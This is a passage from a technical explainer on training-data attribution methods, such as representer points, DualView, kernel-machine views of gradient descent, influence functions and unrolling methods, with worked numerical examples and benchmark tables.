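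Solving the problem produces a number m_ij ≥ 0 for each example i and each wrong class j. It is zero if the correct class beats class j by more than the margin. The logit for class c is

Σ_{i in c} (Σ_{j≠c} m_ij)(f_i · q) − Σ_{i not in c} m_ic (f_i · q)

In a support vector machine, only examples on or inside the margin, called support vectors, affect the logit of class c. Those of class c raise it, and those of other classes lower it. With two classes, an example whose correct logit is higher by 3 has a weight of exactly zero. Under cross-entropy, the correct class would have a probability of 95%, so the example would have about 5% of the maximum weight.

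A larger K produces fewer support vectors but takes longer to fit. On CIFAR-10, fitting took less than a minute at K = 0.001 and 61 hours at K = 100, while test accuracy rose only from 84.2% to 86.2%. Yolcu and colleagues recommend values around 0.001, since the number of support vectors hardly falls at larger values.

They compared the method with others on four tests. In the first, the highest-scoring training image should belong to the class that the network chose. For the second, they merged classes at random before training, and the highest-scoring image should come from the same original class as the test image. The third measures how early a ranking finds wrong labels. In the last, they added a frame to some of the training images of one class, so that the network learned to associate the frame with that class. When a framed test image then fools the network, the highest-scoring training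 image should also have a frame. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Same class | Same original class | Wrong labels | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualView | 0.868 | 0.486 | 0.826 | 0.430 |
| Representer points | 0.614 | 0.358 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
| Influence functions, last layer only | 0.835 | 0.480 | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| Gradient similarity, whole network | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| Random scores | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.030 |

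DualView is the only method that clearly beats random scores on all four tests, and it does so on MNIST as well. But its result on the first test is less impressive than it looks, because DualView can hardly fail that test if the features are non-negative, as they usually are in such networks. Only examples of class c can then raise the logit for c. The frame test on CIFAR-10 used only 72 images, because the frame rarely fooled the network.

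Yolcu and colleagues found that representer points were no better than chance at detecting wrong labels. This seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues, but the two groups ranked the examples differently. Yeh and colleagues ranked each example by the global weight for its own label, while Yolcu and colleagues added up its absolute contributions to all the test predictions. The second ranking also places examples higher if they resemble many test images, which has little to do with whether their labels are right.

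On CIFAR-10, DualView took 42 seconds to fit and representer points took 65, and each then needed about 0.003 seconds per test image, compared with 785 seconds for influence functions. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025) reports that an expanded version of DualView is up to 4.1 million times faster than the original influence functions and up to 11,000 times faster than their most efficient approximation.

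The expanded version also shows which parts of the two images produce the match. The dot product f_i · q is a sum over features, and a standard technique can trace each feature back to the pixels to produce heatmaps. Yolcu and colleagues tested this on a handwritten 2. Its three best matches had a similar arc at the top, and the next two did not. Erasing the arc from the test image lowered the scores of the first three by about 67% and those of the other two by about 51%, so the heatmaps had shown a part of the digit that affected the scores. Yolcu and colleagues hope to apply the method to large language models, but fitting a support vector machine becomes slow on large datasets and is hard to spread over many processors.

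### Does the new layer explain the old one?

Both methods usually explain a replacement for the last layer, and the replacement may not work like the original. *Beyond Prediction Similarity* notes that, in general, a surrogate can make the same predictions as a model for completely different reasons. *Faithful to What?* describes surrogates that closely matched a regression network but missed its gains in accuracy over simpler models.

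A new last layer can differ less from the original network than most surrogates can, because it uses the network's own features. If it reproduced the original logits exactly for enough linearly independent feature vectors, it would have to be the same matrix as the original layer. Matching the probabilities is a weaker requirement, because very different logits can give almost the same probabilities. With two classes, for example, logit differences of 8 and 12 both give the leading class a probability above 99.9%.

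Yolcu and colleagues defend their use of a support vector machine by citing proofs that gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the solution with the largest margin. The proofs require certain conditions, including training data that the network can separate perfectly, but experiments have found the same tendency in more realistic networks. A support vector machine is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a last layer after long training. It is less convincing for a short fine-tuning run, in which the weights stay close to where they started.

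Close agreement between the layers would not settle which training examples are responsible for a prediction. Fitting the last layer to the labels, to the model's own probabilities or to a margin can give similar predictions with different global weights, so the explanation depends partly on the choice of loss. Before drawing conclusions from the top examples, it would be sensible to check whether they stay the same under another loss or another value of λ.

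### A few examples that appear everywhere

When the labels are the targets, an example's global weight is proportional to its remaining error. An image whose label gets a probability of 5% has 950 times the global weight of one whose label gets 99.9%, so it will outrank the second image in the explanation of almost any test image of that class, even one that looks much more like the second. Yolcu and colleagues mention that influence functions also favour examples with a high loss.

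The four photographs that inhibited "antelope" in all 12 cases may be an example of this, although the 12 test images probably also had similar features. The repetition was useful there because it exposed a fault in the data. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why the network classified a particular image as it did, because they get the same few odd examples as for every other image.

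Arguably, the formula is right to emphasise these examples. The penalty constantly pulls the weights towards zero, and only examples with some remaining error pull the other way. If a well-learned image contributes almost nothing to this balance, a low score is correct. A support vector machine gives such images no weight at all and limits any single example's weight for its own class to K. Cross-entropy already has an equivalent limit, 1/(2λn), so changing the loss doesn't prevent hard examples from dominating.

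### What the features leave out

The most serious limitation is that the last layer receives features that the lower layers have already computed. Suppose a training image helped the lower layers to recognise stripes, and the network now classifies that image with near certainty. Its global weight is close to zero, so it will hardly appear in the explanation for a zebra, although the features that identify the zebra may depend on it. Madsen and colleagues consider this a disadvantage compared with influence functions, which can take the whole network into account.

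The test with merged classes suggests that this matters in practice. On CIFAR-10, all three methods that used only the last layer scored below 0.49, while gradient similarity across the whole network scored 0.841. When cats and ships are merged into one class, training does little to keep them apart in the network's last features, but the lower layers still process them differently. The comparison is imperfect because gradient similarity also leaves out the error signals and divides by the size of each training gradient.

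The objection doesn't apply when developers freeze the lower layers and train only the last layer on new data, as when they train a small classifier on top of an existing language model. The features then don't depend on the new examples, so a converged and regularised last layer contains everything the model learned from them. Full fine-tuning and LoRA usually change many layers below the last one, and representer points can't attribute those changes to any example.

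## Extending the decomposition to a whole network

The dual form also applies to the layers below the last one, but it explains each layer's output only for a given query. The layers' separate sums don't together explain the network's final output. A two-layer network with one weight per layer is enough to show why.

The network has a lower weight u and an upper weight v, and it returns v · u · x for an input x. Both weights start at 1. The network takes one gradient step on the input 1 with a target of 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Its output before the step is 1, which is too low by 1, so the step raises both weights to 1.1. The output for the same input is then 1.21, an increase of 0.21.

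The upper layer's dual form has one key (1) and one error signal (0.1). The query is 1.1, so the training example contributes 0.11. The other 0.10 is in the initial term W₀q, because training changed the query as well. We can try to recover it by passing the lower layer's contribution of 0.1 through v. Using v's initial value of 1 gives 0.10 and the correct total, but using its final value of 1.1 gives 0.11, which makes the total 0.01 too high. That 0.01 is the product of the two layers' changes, and nothing in the arithmetic determines which layer it belongs to.

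If u had learned from one example and v from another, the 0.01 would come from the pair together, as happened with the query and key matrices in self-attention. More layers produce interactions between larger groups of examples. The nonlinear steps between layers make the examples' contributions even harder to separate. Where a step sets negative numbers to zero, one example's contribution may pass through or vanish depending on the sum of the others.

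But the interaction is a product of two changes, so it shrinks with the square of the step size. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, each step's interaction would be 10,000 times smaller, while the network would need only about 100 times as many steps. Over many tiny steps, the interactions within steps therefore add up to a negligible amount. Interactions between steps remain, but they appear as changes in the network's gradients during training.

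### Domingos's derivation

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, took this idea to its limit, gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights move continuously. Let θ be all the network's weights in one long vector, and f(q) its output for a test input q, which we take to be a single number. Inputs are now those of the whole network, such as an image, instead of the vectors that enter one layer. Gradient flow moves the weights against the gradient of the total loss:

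dθ/dt = −Σ_i ∇L_i

The loss on example i depends on the weights only through the output f(x_i). By the chain rule, its gradient is therefore ℓ_i ∇f(x_i), where ℓ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output:

dθ/dt = −Σ_i ℓ_i(t) ∇f(x_i)

As the weights move, the output for the test input changes at the rate ∇f(q) · dθ/dt. Substituting the previous line gives

df(q)/dt = −Σ_i ℓ_i(t) K_t(q, x_i), with K_t(q, x_i) = ∇f(q) · ∇f(x_i)

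K_t is the tangent kernel. It measures how much a small step on x_i moves the output for q at time t. Adding up the changes over the whole of training, from time 0 to T, gives

f_T(q) = f_0(q) − Σ_i ∫ ℓ_i(t) K_t(q, x_i) dt

This is the initial network's output plus one contribution per training example, and each contribution is again an error multiplied by a similarity. The attention weights of the individual layers are still in there, because each linear layer's share of this dot product again splits into two factors:

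K_t(q, x_i) = Σ_layers (x_i · q)(d_i · d_q)

In this line, x_i and q are the vectors that enter the layer, and d_i and d_q are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. For text, each layer's term is also a sum over pairs of token positions. Key drift is not a problem here because the same weights process both inputs at every moment.

Domingos then took one more step. He defined the path kernel as the tangent kernel summed over training, K_path = ∫ K_t dt, and multiplied and divided each contribution by it:

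f_T(q) = f_0(q) + Σ_i a_i K_path(q, x_i), with a_i = −∫ ℓ_i K_t dt / ∫ K_t dt

This looks like a kernel machine, a model that stores training examples and compares new inputs with them. For a single linear layer, the kernel reduces to the dot product, which recovers the 1964 result for the perceptron. Domingos concluded that deep networks essentially memorise their training data, and questioned the common view that they discover new representations of it.

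### Objections to the kernel-machine reading

In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has the same weight for every query. Domingos's weight a_i depends on the query q, as he acknowledged in a remark. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret" and suggest stopping before the last step of the derivation. They point out that only the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine.

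The last step can also fail outright, because the tangent kernel between two different inputs may change sign. Suppose training lasts one unit of time, with K_t = 1 and ℓ_i = −1 in the first half, and K_t = −1 and ℓ_i = −0.5 in the second. The example contributes 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to the output, but its path kernel is zero, so no finite a_i can reproduce that contribution. This is a problem for calling the network a kernel machine, but the sum of contributions still holds, and attribution needs only that sum.

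The path kernel is also unknown until training is over, because it depends on the route the network's weights took, and so on the data and the labels. With standard kernel methods, someone chooses the kernel first and then fits the example weights. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, tracked the kernel of small networks and saw it develop a structure that reflects the classes. This weakens Domingos's conclusion about representations. A network that has learned to detect stripes has different gradients from one that has not, so the kernel still contains the learned representation.

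Domingos argued that practical learning rates, such as 0.001, are small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation, and left larger steps as an open question. Courtois and colleagues derived a version for finite steps, with an error term that grows with the sum of the squared learning rates. Guo and colleagues extended the formula to training with random batches, momentum and Adam, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Their formula gives the output averaged over the random choice of batches, so it is of limited use for explaining why a particular model gave a particular answer.

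### An exact version for finite steps

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the error. In real training the weights jump from θ_s to θ_{s+1}. We can pretend that they slide there along a straight line. The output's total change is then its rate of change summed along the line:

f_{s+1}(q) − f_s(q) = [∫₀¹ ∇f(q) dr] · (θ_{s+1} − θ_s)

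where r runs from 0 to 1 and the gradient at r uses the weights θ_s + r(θ_{s+1} − θ_s). This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it holds for steps of any size. The second factor is the update that training really made, a sum of gradients that all come from the start of the step. So the test input's gradient is an average over the line, while the training gradients stay fixed.

In the two-weight network, the gradient of the output is (1, 1) before the step and (1.1, 1.1) after it. A plain discretisation of Domingos's formula uses only the first gradient and gives a change of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20. Averaging the two gradients gives (1.05, 1.05) and the correct change, 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.21. Bell and colleagues compared the two kinds of gradient during actual training and found that using only the first causes a significant error at the usual step sizes.

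The exact sum still requires choosing a route between the endpoints. Every route gives the same total, but the shares of individual weights and examples can differ. The straight line splits the 0.01 interaction equally between the two layers, whereas changing u first and v second would give shares of 0.10 and 0.11. The straight line is the natural choice, although the network never passed through the points on it during training.

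Bell and colleagues derive a separate kernel machine for each training step. These merge into one if ℓ_i stays constant throughout training. Cross-entropy meets this condition if the network outputs log-probabilities, because the loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class and its derivative is always −1. The example weights no longer depend on the test input, but the kernel now contains the information about how wrong the network was, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. The kernel also has to treat the same image differently depending on whether it is a training or a test input.

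Merging the machines into a proper kernel machine also requires an initial network that gives the same output for every input. Bell and colleagues met this requirement by setting the last layer's initial weights to zero. A pretrained model doesn't meet it, but that hardly matters for fine-tuning, since f_0(q) is the pretrained model's answer and the contributions account for everything that changed.

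### The theorem for AdamW

Eichin and colleagues extended the exact version to AdamW in their framework ExPLAIND. After N steps, the output is

f_N(q) = f_0(q) − Σ_k Σ_s φ_s(q) · ψ_s(x_k) − Σ_s φ_s(q) · r_s

where k runs over training examples and s over steps.

As before, the test feature map φ_s(q) is the gradient of the output for q, averaged along the line from θ_s to θ_{s+1}.

The training feature map ψ_s(x_k) is the part of the update at step s that came from example k:

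ψ_s(x_k) = Σ_i α_{s,i} w_{i,k} ∇L_k(θ_i) / (√v_s + ε)

The sum runs over every step i up to s at which the example was in the batch, and w_{i,k} is its weight in that batch. Earlier steps count because momentum carries their gradients forward. With a learning rate of η_s and a momentum setting of β, the coefficient is

α_{s,i} = η_s (1 − β) β^{s−i} / (1 − β^{s+1})

The division by √v_s + ε is Adam's separate scaling of each weight.

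The weight-decay term is r_s = η_s λ θ_s, where λ is the strength of the decay. As in a single layer, this term doesn't belong to any training example.

Each dot product is a sum over weights, so we can add up the contributions by example, by layer, by period of training, or by any combination of these. The theorem also applies to internal activations and to any differentiable function of the output, such as the loss or the gap between two answers.

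To compute φ_s, one has to approximate the integral by evaluating the gradient at a number of points along each update. Eichin and colleagues checked how often the resulting sum gave the same classification as the network itself:

| Network | Task | Agreement, 10 points per update | Agreement, 100 points per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | handwritten digits | 99.8% | 100% |
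| One-layer transformer | addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |

Presumably the transformer's gradients changed more within each update, so ten points were too few. Since the theorem is exact, the table tests the numerical integration and the code, and provides little evidence about whether the contributions are a good explanation.

A pruning test comes closer to that. Eichin and colleagues removed all but the highest-scoring weights from the digit classifier, leaving the output layer intact. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, the classifier was about as accurate as one pruned by a standard method that retrains repeatedly, and its outputs stayed closer to the original's. This supports the scores for weights, but the scores for training examples need a different test. Eichin and colleagues caution against reading either kind of score as causal.

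A full ExPLAIND run takes much more compute than training. It took about 20 hours on an H200, whereas training the small models took less than 5 hours in total on part of an A100, an older and smaller processor. The run also needs the weights from every training step. Leaving out some steps saves time. For the digit classifier, the sum stayed accurate without the 40% of steps that least changed the loss on held-out images.

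### Findings on grokking and on EuroLLM

The transformer in the table is a standard case of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later gets new cases right. It learned from 4,000 sums of the form a + b modulo 113. By about step 800 it answered nearly all the training sums correctly but almost none of the test sums. It reached 100% accuracy on the test sums at step 1,939.

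Eichin and colleagues added up the contributions by layer and by stage of training. The output layer had the most influence while the network was memorising. The attention and feed-forward layers in the middle came next, and the embeddings became important only late. They interpret the final stage as the outer layers adjusting to a general method that the middle layers had already learned, whereas earlier research had described it mainly as a clean-up of memorised answers. After memorisation, the contributions of individual sums formed a repeating pattern that followed the results modulo 113, with a short cycle at first and longer ones later.

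They then tested the interpretation by moving layers between networks. A new network that received the trained attention layer and first feed-forward layer, with random weights elsewhere, got test sums right within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation stage. The attention layer alone was enough for this. Putting the fully trained outer layers into half-trained networks also improved their accuracy. These experiments provide most of the causal evidence, and the decomposition suggested which layers to move.

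EuroLLM is a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on 4 trillion tokens. That run was far too large to decompose in full, so Eichin and colleagues used 37 saved checkpoints. At each one, they made a single update on a newly sampled batch of 3,072 text sequences and decomposed the resulting change in loss on other text. The contributions matched the actual change, which averaged −0.0006, to within about one part in 10,000. Up to about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the feed-forward layers. After that, the attention layers and the lower and middle parts of the network became more important.

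This shows the calculation is feasible for a model of that size. But the 37 updates are simulated, and nearly all of the real training happened between the checkpoints, so the contributions don't add up to the finished model. Eichin and colleagues also summed the gradients over each batch, so an answer can't be traced to a particular text.

### When one snapshot is enough

The need to follow the whole path goes away if the tangent kernel hardly changes during training. K_t can then come out of the integral as K_0, the kernel of the initial network:

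f_T(q) ≈ f_0(q) + Σ_i c_i K_0(q, x_i), with c_i = −∫ ℓ_i(t) dt

Each example now has the same weight for every test input, and the kernel is known before training starts. With a squared loss and a small penalty σ, the weights have the closed form c = (K + σI)⁻¹ e, where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training examples and e holds the initial model's errors on them. This resembles the representer formula, but it covers every layer.

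Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that the kernel stays constant during training in suitably initialised networks of infinite width, and named it the neural tangent kernel. Each weight in such a network barely moves, so the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. Researchers call this lazy training. Real networks trained from scratch usually leave this regime, but fine-tuning is more likely to stay in it because the model starts close to its final state.

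Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters), using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 tasks, a classifier built from the pretrained model's kernel did about as well as fine-tuning. On 8 of those, fine-tuning also behaved roughly as the theory predicts. The tasks had to be worded as a blank for the model to fill, such as "It was ___" after a film review, with "great" or "terrible" as the possible answers. Without such a prompt, the kernel classifier fell behind fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the difference had been only 3. They attribute this to a good prompt turning the task into one the model can already partly do, so that fine-tuning needs to change the model very little.

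Malladi and colleagues used generous criteria. They counted the output as nearly linear if the linear approximation achieved half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel as fixed if its entries changed, on average, by less than twice their original size. They chose both thresholds by hand and advised readers to look at the underlying numbers. For attribution, the doubling of a kernel entry is a serious error because it doubles that example's apparent contribution.

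In later tests on larger models, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*) tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during LoRA fine-tuning. The kernels changed in size but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the initial kernel. They also proved that if the kernel changes only in size, training proceeds as it would with the initial kernel, but faster or slower, and they bounded the remaining error. At a cosine of exactly 0.99, the bound is about 14% of the kernel's overall size. An error of that size may be small relative to the whole kernel but large relative to the entry for a pair of dissimilar texts, which was small to begin with.

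They selected 9,000 examples from a large general collection, choosing those with the highest average kernel value to 1,000 examples from a specialist field such as medicine or law. Fine-tuning Llama on both sets raised its average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the specialist examples alone.

One can also push fine-tuning towards the linear regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and proved a bound on the distance from the linear approximation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and measured the gap between the model and its linear approximation as a KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. On a grammar task, a penalty of 10 reduced the gap from 0.21 to 0.14 with no real loss of accuracy. On film reviews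 it fell only from 0.54 to 0.43, and weaker penalties mostly made it slightly larger. A penalty of 50 narrowed both gaps further but lowered accuracy on the grammar task by 5 points.

The widest comparison so far is Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They took published models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared each with the linear approximation around the model it started from. Four had undergone reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and two had undergone supervised fine-tuning on written examples:

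| Starting model | Training | KL divergence from linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.06 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reinforcement learning, code | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | supervised, mixed data | 12.73 |
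| Qwen3-8B-Base | supervised, mathematics and code | 17.95 |

In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the kernel barely changed under reinforcement learning but changed a great deal under supervised fine-tuning. However, both supervised models in the table had learned to write long chains of reasoning, a much bigger change than most fine-tuning aims for. The amount of training may matter as much as the kind. The linear approximation also began to break down under reinforcement learning when Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems for up to 2,048 steps.

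Their finding that reinforcement learning leaves internal features nearly unchanged also appears to conflict with the large changes that *Beyond Fixed Directions* found in a late layer after such training, but the two studies used different measures. Nguyen and colleagues compared the main directions in which activations vary, which can stay the same even when individual vectors change.

One can test the linear approximation for a particular fine-tuned model by comparing f_0(q) + ∇f_0(q) · (θ_T − θ_0) with the model's actual output on the prompts of interest. Computing the approximation requires only the weights before and after fine-tuning. If the two outputs disagree, a single snapshot of the kernel will not account for the model's answers. If they agree, the snapshot supplies the similarities, but one still needs to get the example weights c_i from a record of the errors during training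 or solve for them with the fine-tuning data.

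## Why a contribution is not a causal effect

Most methods of training-data attribution compare gradients. They score a training example by how well its weight gradient lines up with that of the test example, and in a linear layer this comes down to the same dot products as the dual form. If the training example has the input x and the output gradient g, and the test example has x′ and g′, the dot product of their weight gradients splits into two factors, as it did for the signed scores earlier:

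⟨g xᵀ, g′ x′ᵀ⟩ = (x · x′)(g · g′)

which is the similarity of the inputs times the similarity of the errors. In the first worked example, the training input was (1, 2, 0) and its output gradient was (−2, 1). Suppose the test input (0, 1, 3) has the output gradient (1, 1). The input similarity is 2 and the error similarity is −1, so the product is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step therefore raised the test loss by about 0.2.

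The attention weight is the first factor alone. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this factor is proportional to the effect of an imaginary training step that ignores the label and pushes up the output for the training input. A picture of a 6 has the same attention weight whether it is labeled 6 or 0, although training on the two labels moves the network in different directions. Li and colleagues found that restoring the missing error terms closes much of the gap between similarity scores and gradient-based scores.

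### Ghost methods and TracIn

"Ghost" methods use the factorisation to store only x and g, without ever building the full weight gradient. The name comes from ghost clipping, a technique for training on private data that limits the length of each example's gradient and computes that length from the two vectors. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (Yang, Huang and Liu, 2025) describes the version for attribution, which multiplies the two similarities in each layer and sums the results across layers.

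For text, each layer's score is a sum over all pairs of token positions, one from each passage:

Σ_s Σ_t (x_s · x′_t)(g_s · g′_t)

The number of pairs grows with the square of the passage length, so the factorised form isn't always more efficient. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that estimates the efficiency of both forms for each layer and picks the more efficient one. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the vectors take less space than the full gradient for passages shorter than 2,048 tokens.

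Yang and colleagues think that the error similarities get noisier as backpropagation carries the errors down through the layers. They therefore used the output layer's error similarity for every layer, but kept each layer's own input similarity. They compared this simplified score with the Shapley value, which is an example's average effect when the examples in a batch are added in random order. In a 125-million-parameter language model, the simplified score had an average correlation of 0.96 with the Shapley value, compared with 0.90 for the ghost score. The comparison covered batches of 16 examples at separate checkpoints, so it shows little about effects that build up over a whole training run.

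TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does add up the effects over a run. Each time training uses an example, TracIn takes the dot product of its gradient with the test example's gradient, multiplies it by the learning rate and adds it to the example's score:

score = Σ_t η_t ∇L_t(x) · ∇L_t(x′)

The result approximates how much all the steps on that example lowered the test loss. In practice, TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every step. Like Domingos's path integral, it compares the training and test examples under the same weights, whereas the dual form compares an old key with a final query. But TracIn and the dual form both describe the steps that training actually took, and neither shows which steps it would have taken without the example.

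### Two copies of one example

Take a model with a single weight, which starts at 0 and multiplies the input. It is trained on two copies of the same example, with input 1 and target 1. Each step uses both copies, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The copies always have the same error, so they contribute equally. By the time the weight has converged to 1, each has contributed 0.5.

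Deleting one copy's terms from the sum leaves an output of 0.5. But if we train the model again without that copy, the output still converges to 1, because the other copy is enough to teach the same thing. It only takes longer:

| Steps | Output with both copies | Contribution of each copy | Output after retraining with one copy | Counterfactual effect of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
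| 2 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

After one step, the contribution and the counterfactual effect are equal. They differ at the second step because the error signals now depend on the first update. With both copies in training, the output is already 0.2, so each copy has an error of 0.8 and an error signal of 0.08. With only one copy, the output is 0.1 and the error signal is 0.09. The remaining copy's larger error signals make up for part of the removed copy's contribution, and eventually for all of it.

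An example can also affect the output more than its contribution suggests. In the earlier two-step calculation, training on A = (1, 0) and then on B = (1, 1) gave the weights (0.25, −0.25), so the output for the test input (0, 1) is −0.25. A contributes nothing to this output because it is at right angles to the test input. But without A, the model would already have predicted B correctly, B's error signal would have been zero, and the output would have been 0. Removing A therefore changes the output by as much as removing B.

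For this reason, researchers who use contributions sometimes add a retraining test. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) uses representer points to find which individual animals in the training photographs contributed most to a learned concept. It then removes each animal's photographs in turn and refits the classifier that detects the concept, because a large contribution need not mean a large influence on the fit.

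This is leave-one-out retraining, the most direct way to measure a counterfactual effect. *GUDA* (2026) defines "counterfactual" this way, as a comparison of models trained with and without a group of data. Leave-one-out retraining requires a separate training run for every example or group, so most attribution research looks for ways to predict the result without retraining.

### Influence functions

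Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017. Instead of removing an example, one reduces its weight in the training loss by a tiny amount and works out how far the best solution moves. Scaling this up to full removal gives the estimate. As Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write it, removing example m from N training examples changes a measurement f, such as the loss on a test question, by about

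(1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_m

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Without H⁻¹, the formula would be a dot product of gradients. The inverse accounts for how the rest of the training data constrains the weights when one example is removed. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the other examples keep the weights close to their current values, so removing one makes little difference.

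This gives the right answer for the two copies. At w = 1 neither copy has any error, so both gradients, and therefore both scores, are zero. But adding the scores to predict the effect of removing both copies would give zero, which is wrong because with no training data the weight would stay at 0.

The derivation requires the training loss to have a single best solution and training to have reached it. Neural networks usually have many solutions, and developers often stop training before it converges, but researchers put the final weights into the formula anyway. The formula also ignores the order of training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, object that two copies of a text get identical scores even if one was used on the first day of training and the other on the last. Bae and colleagues add that when a model is trained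 on one dataset and then another, the formula treats the final weights as optimal for both, although the model may have forgotten much of the first.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can invert it exactly for a large network. A common approximation, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately and splits that layer's block of the Hessian into one part for the inputs and one for the output gradients.

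Influence functions and gradient similarity measure different things, so they can disagree even without such approximations. Li and colleagues tested this with a small classifier of clothing images that has a unique best solution, which let them compute every quantity accurately. Ranking the training images by the effect of a single extra step gave almost no correlation with ranking them by the shift in the best solution. Even removing an example and increasing its weight gave different rankings.

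### Following a removal through training

Unrolling methods follow the actual training run instead of assuming a best solution. Suppose training now uses the two copies one after the other, with a learning rate of 0.5. The first copy contributes 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5. The second then contributes 0.25, so the final output is 0.75. Without the first copy, the full error would have remained and the second would have contributed 0.5. Removing the first copy therefore lowers the output by 0.25, half of what it contributed.

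The general formula for removing an example from step t is

η_t ∇fᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L_t

with one factor in brackets for each later step. In the example, H is 1 and there is one later step, so the bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It turns the contribution of 0.5 into the effect of 0.25. The brackets are thus the correction that takes us from what an example contributed to what its absence would have changed, at least to first order. In a deep network the curvature itself would change after a removal, and the formula ignores this.

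Computing the product exactly means going back through every step of training. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically stable within each. The many factors in a segment then reduce to a single matrix, which they estimate from saved checkpoints. The result is an average over possible training orders, and the method can handle several stages of training.

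Wang and colleagues instead compute a "data value embedding" for each training example, which is the part of the formula that doesn't involve the test example. They approximate the curvature by a sum of outer products of gradients. An example's embedding is then its gradient times the learning rate, minus a share of each later example's embedding. Each share is proportional to the similarity between the two examples' gradients. If a model is trained on one early text about quantum computing and then on many more, the later ones take over most of the first one's influence, as the second copy did above.

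They applied this to Pythia-410M, a small language model. Examples seen in a very short phase at the start of training had a large influence, those seen during the long stretch that followed had little, and those seen towards the end had more again. The rise at the end makes sense, since fewer later steps remain to overwrite the effect of those examples.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training example a weight of 1 and treats training as a function of these weights. It then backpropagates through every training step to compute the derivative of the final measurement with respect to each weight. This derivative is exact for one particular model, with the same initial parameters and data order. Removing an example means lowering its weight from 1 to 0, and MAGIC predicts the result by assuming that the derivative stays constant as the weight falls.

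| Method | Main assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | random differences between runs don't hide the effect | one training run per example |
| Influence functions | training reached a unique best solution | every example's gradient and an approximate inverse Hessian |
| SOURCE | gradients and curvature are stable within each segment | as many times the cost of influence functions as there are checkpoints (six in the tests) |
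| Data value embedding | plain gradient descent, approximate curvature | a compressed gradient for every example at every step, then one dot product per test example |
| MAGIC | repeatable training that responds smoothly to the data weights | three to five training runs per test example |

Requiring smoothness is restrictive because many standard training setups lack it. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and attributing only what comes after. The compute needed per test example is also a problem when there are many test examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by backpropagating weighted mixtures of test examples and reconstructing the individual scores from fewer passes.

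### How well the predictions hold up

Researchers test these methods by removing random parts of the training data, retraining, and correlating the actual changes with the predicted ones. Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of an image classifier's training data and obtained a correlation of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. Results on fine-tuned language models were similar. The predictions got worse when they removed up to 20% of the data, because a linear approximation is less accurate for larger changes.

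The two copies are an extreme case of this. After 10 steps of training on both at once, the exact derivative predicts that removing one copy will lower the output by 0.13. The actual drop is 0.24, and the copy's contribution is 0.45. The derivative underestimates the effect because one copy is half of the training set.

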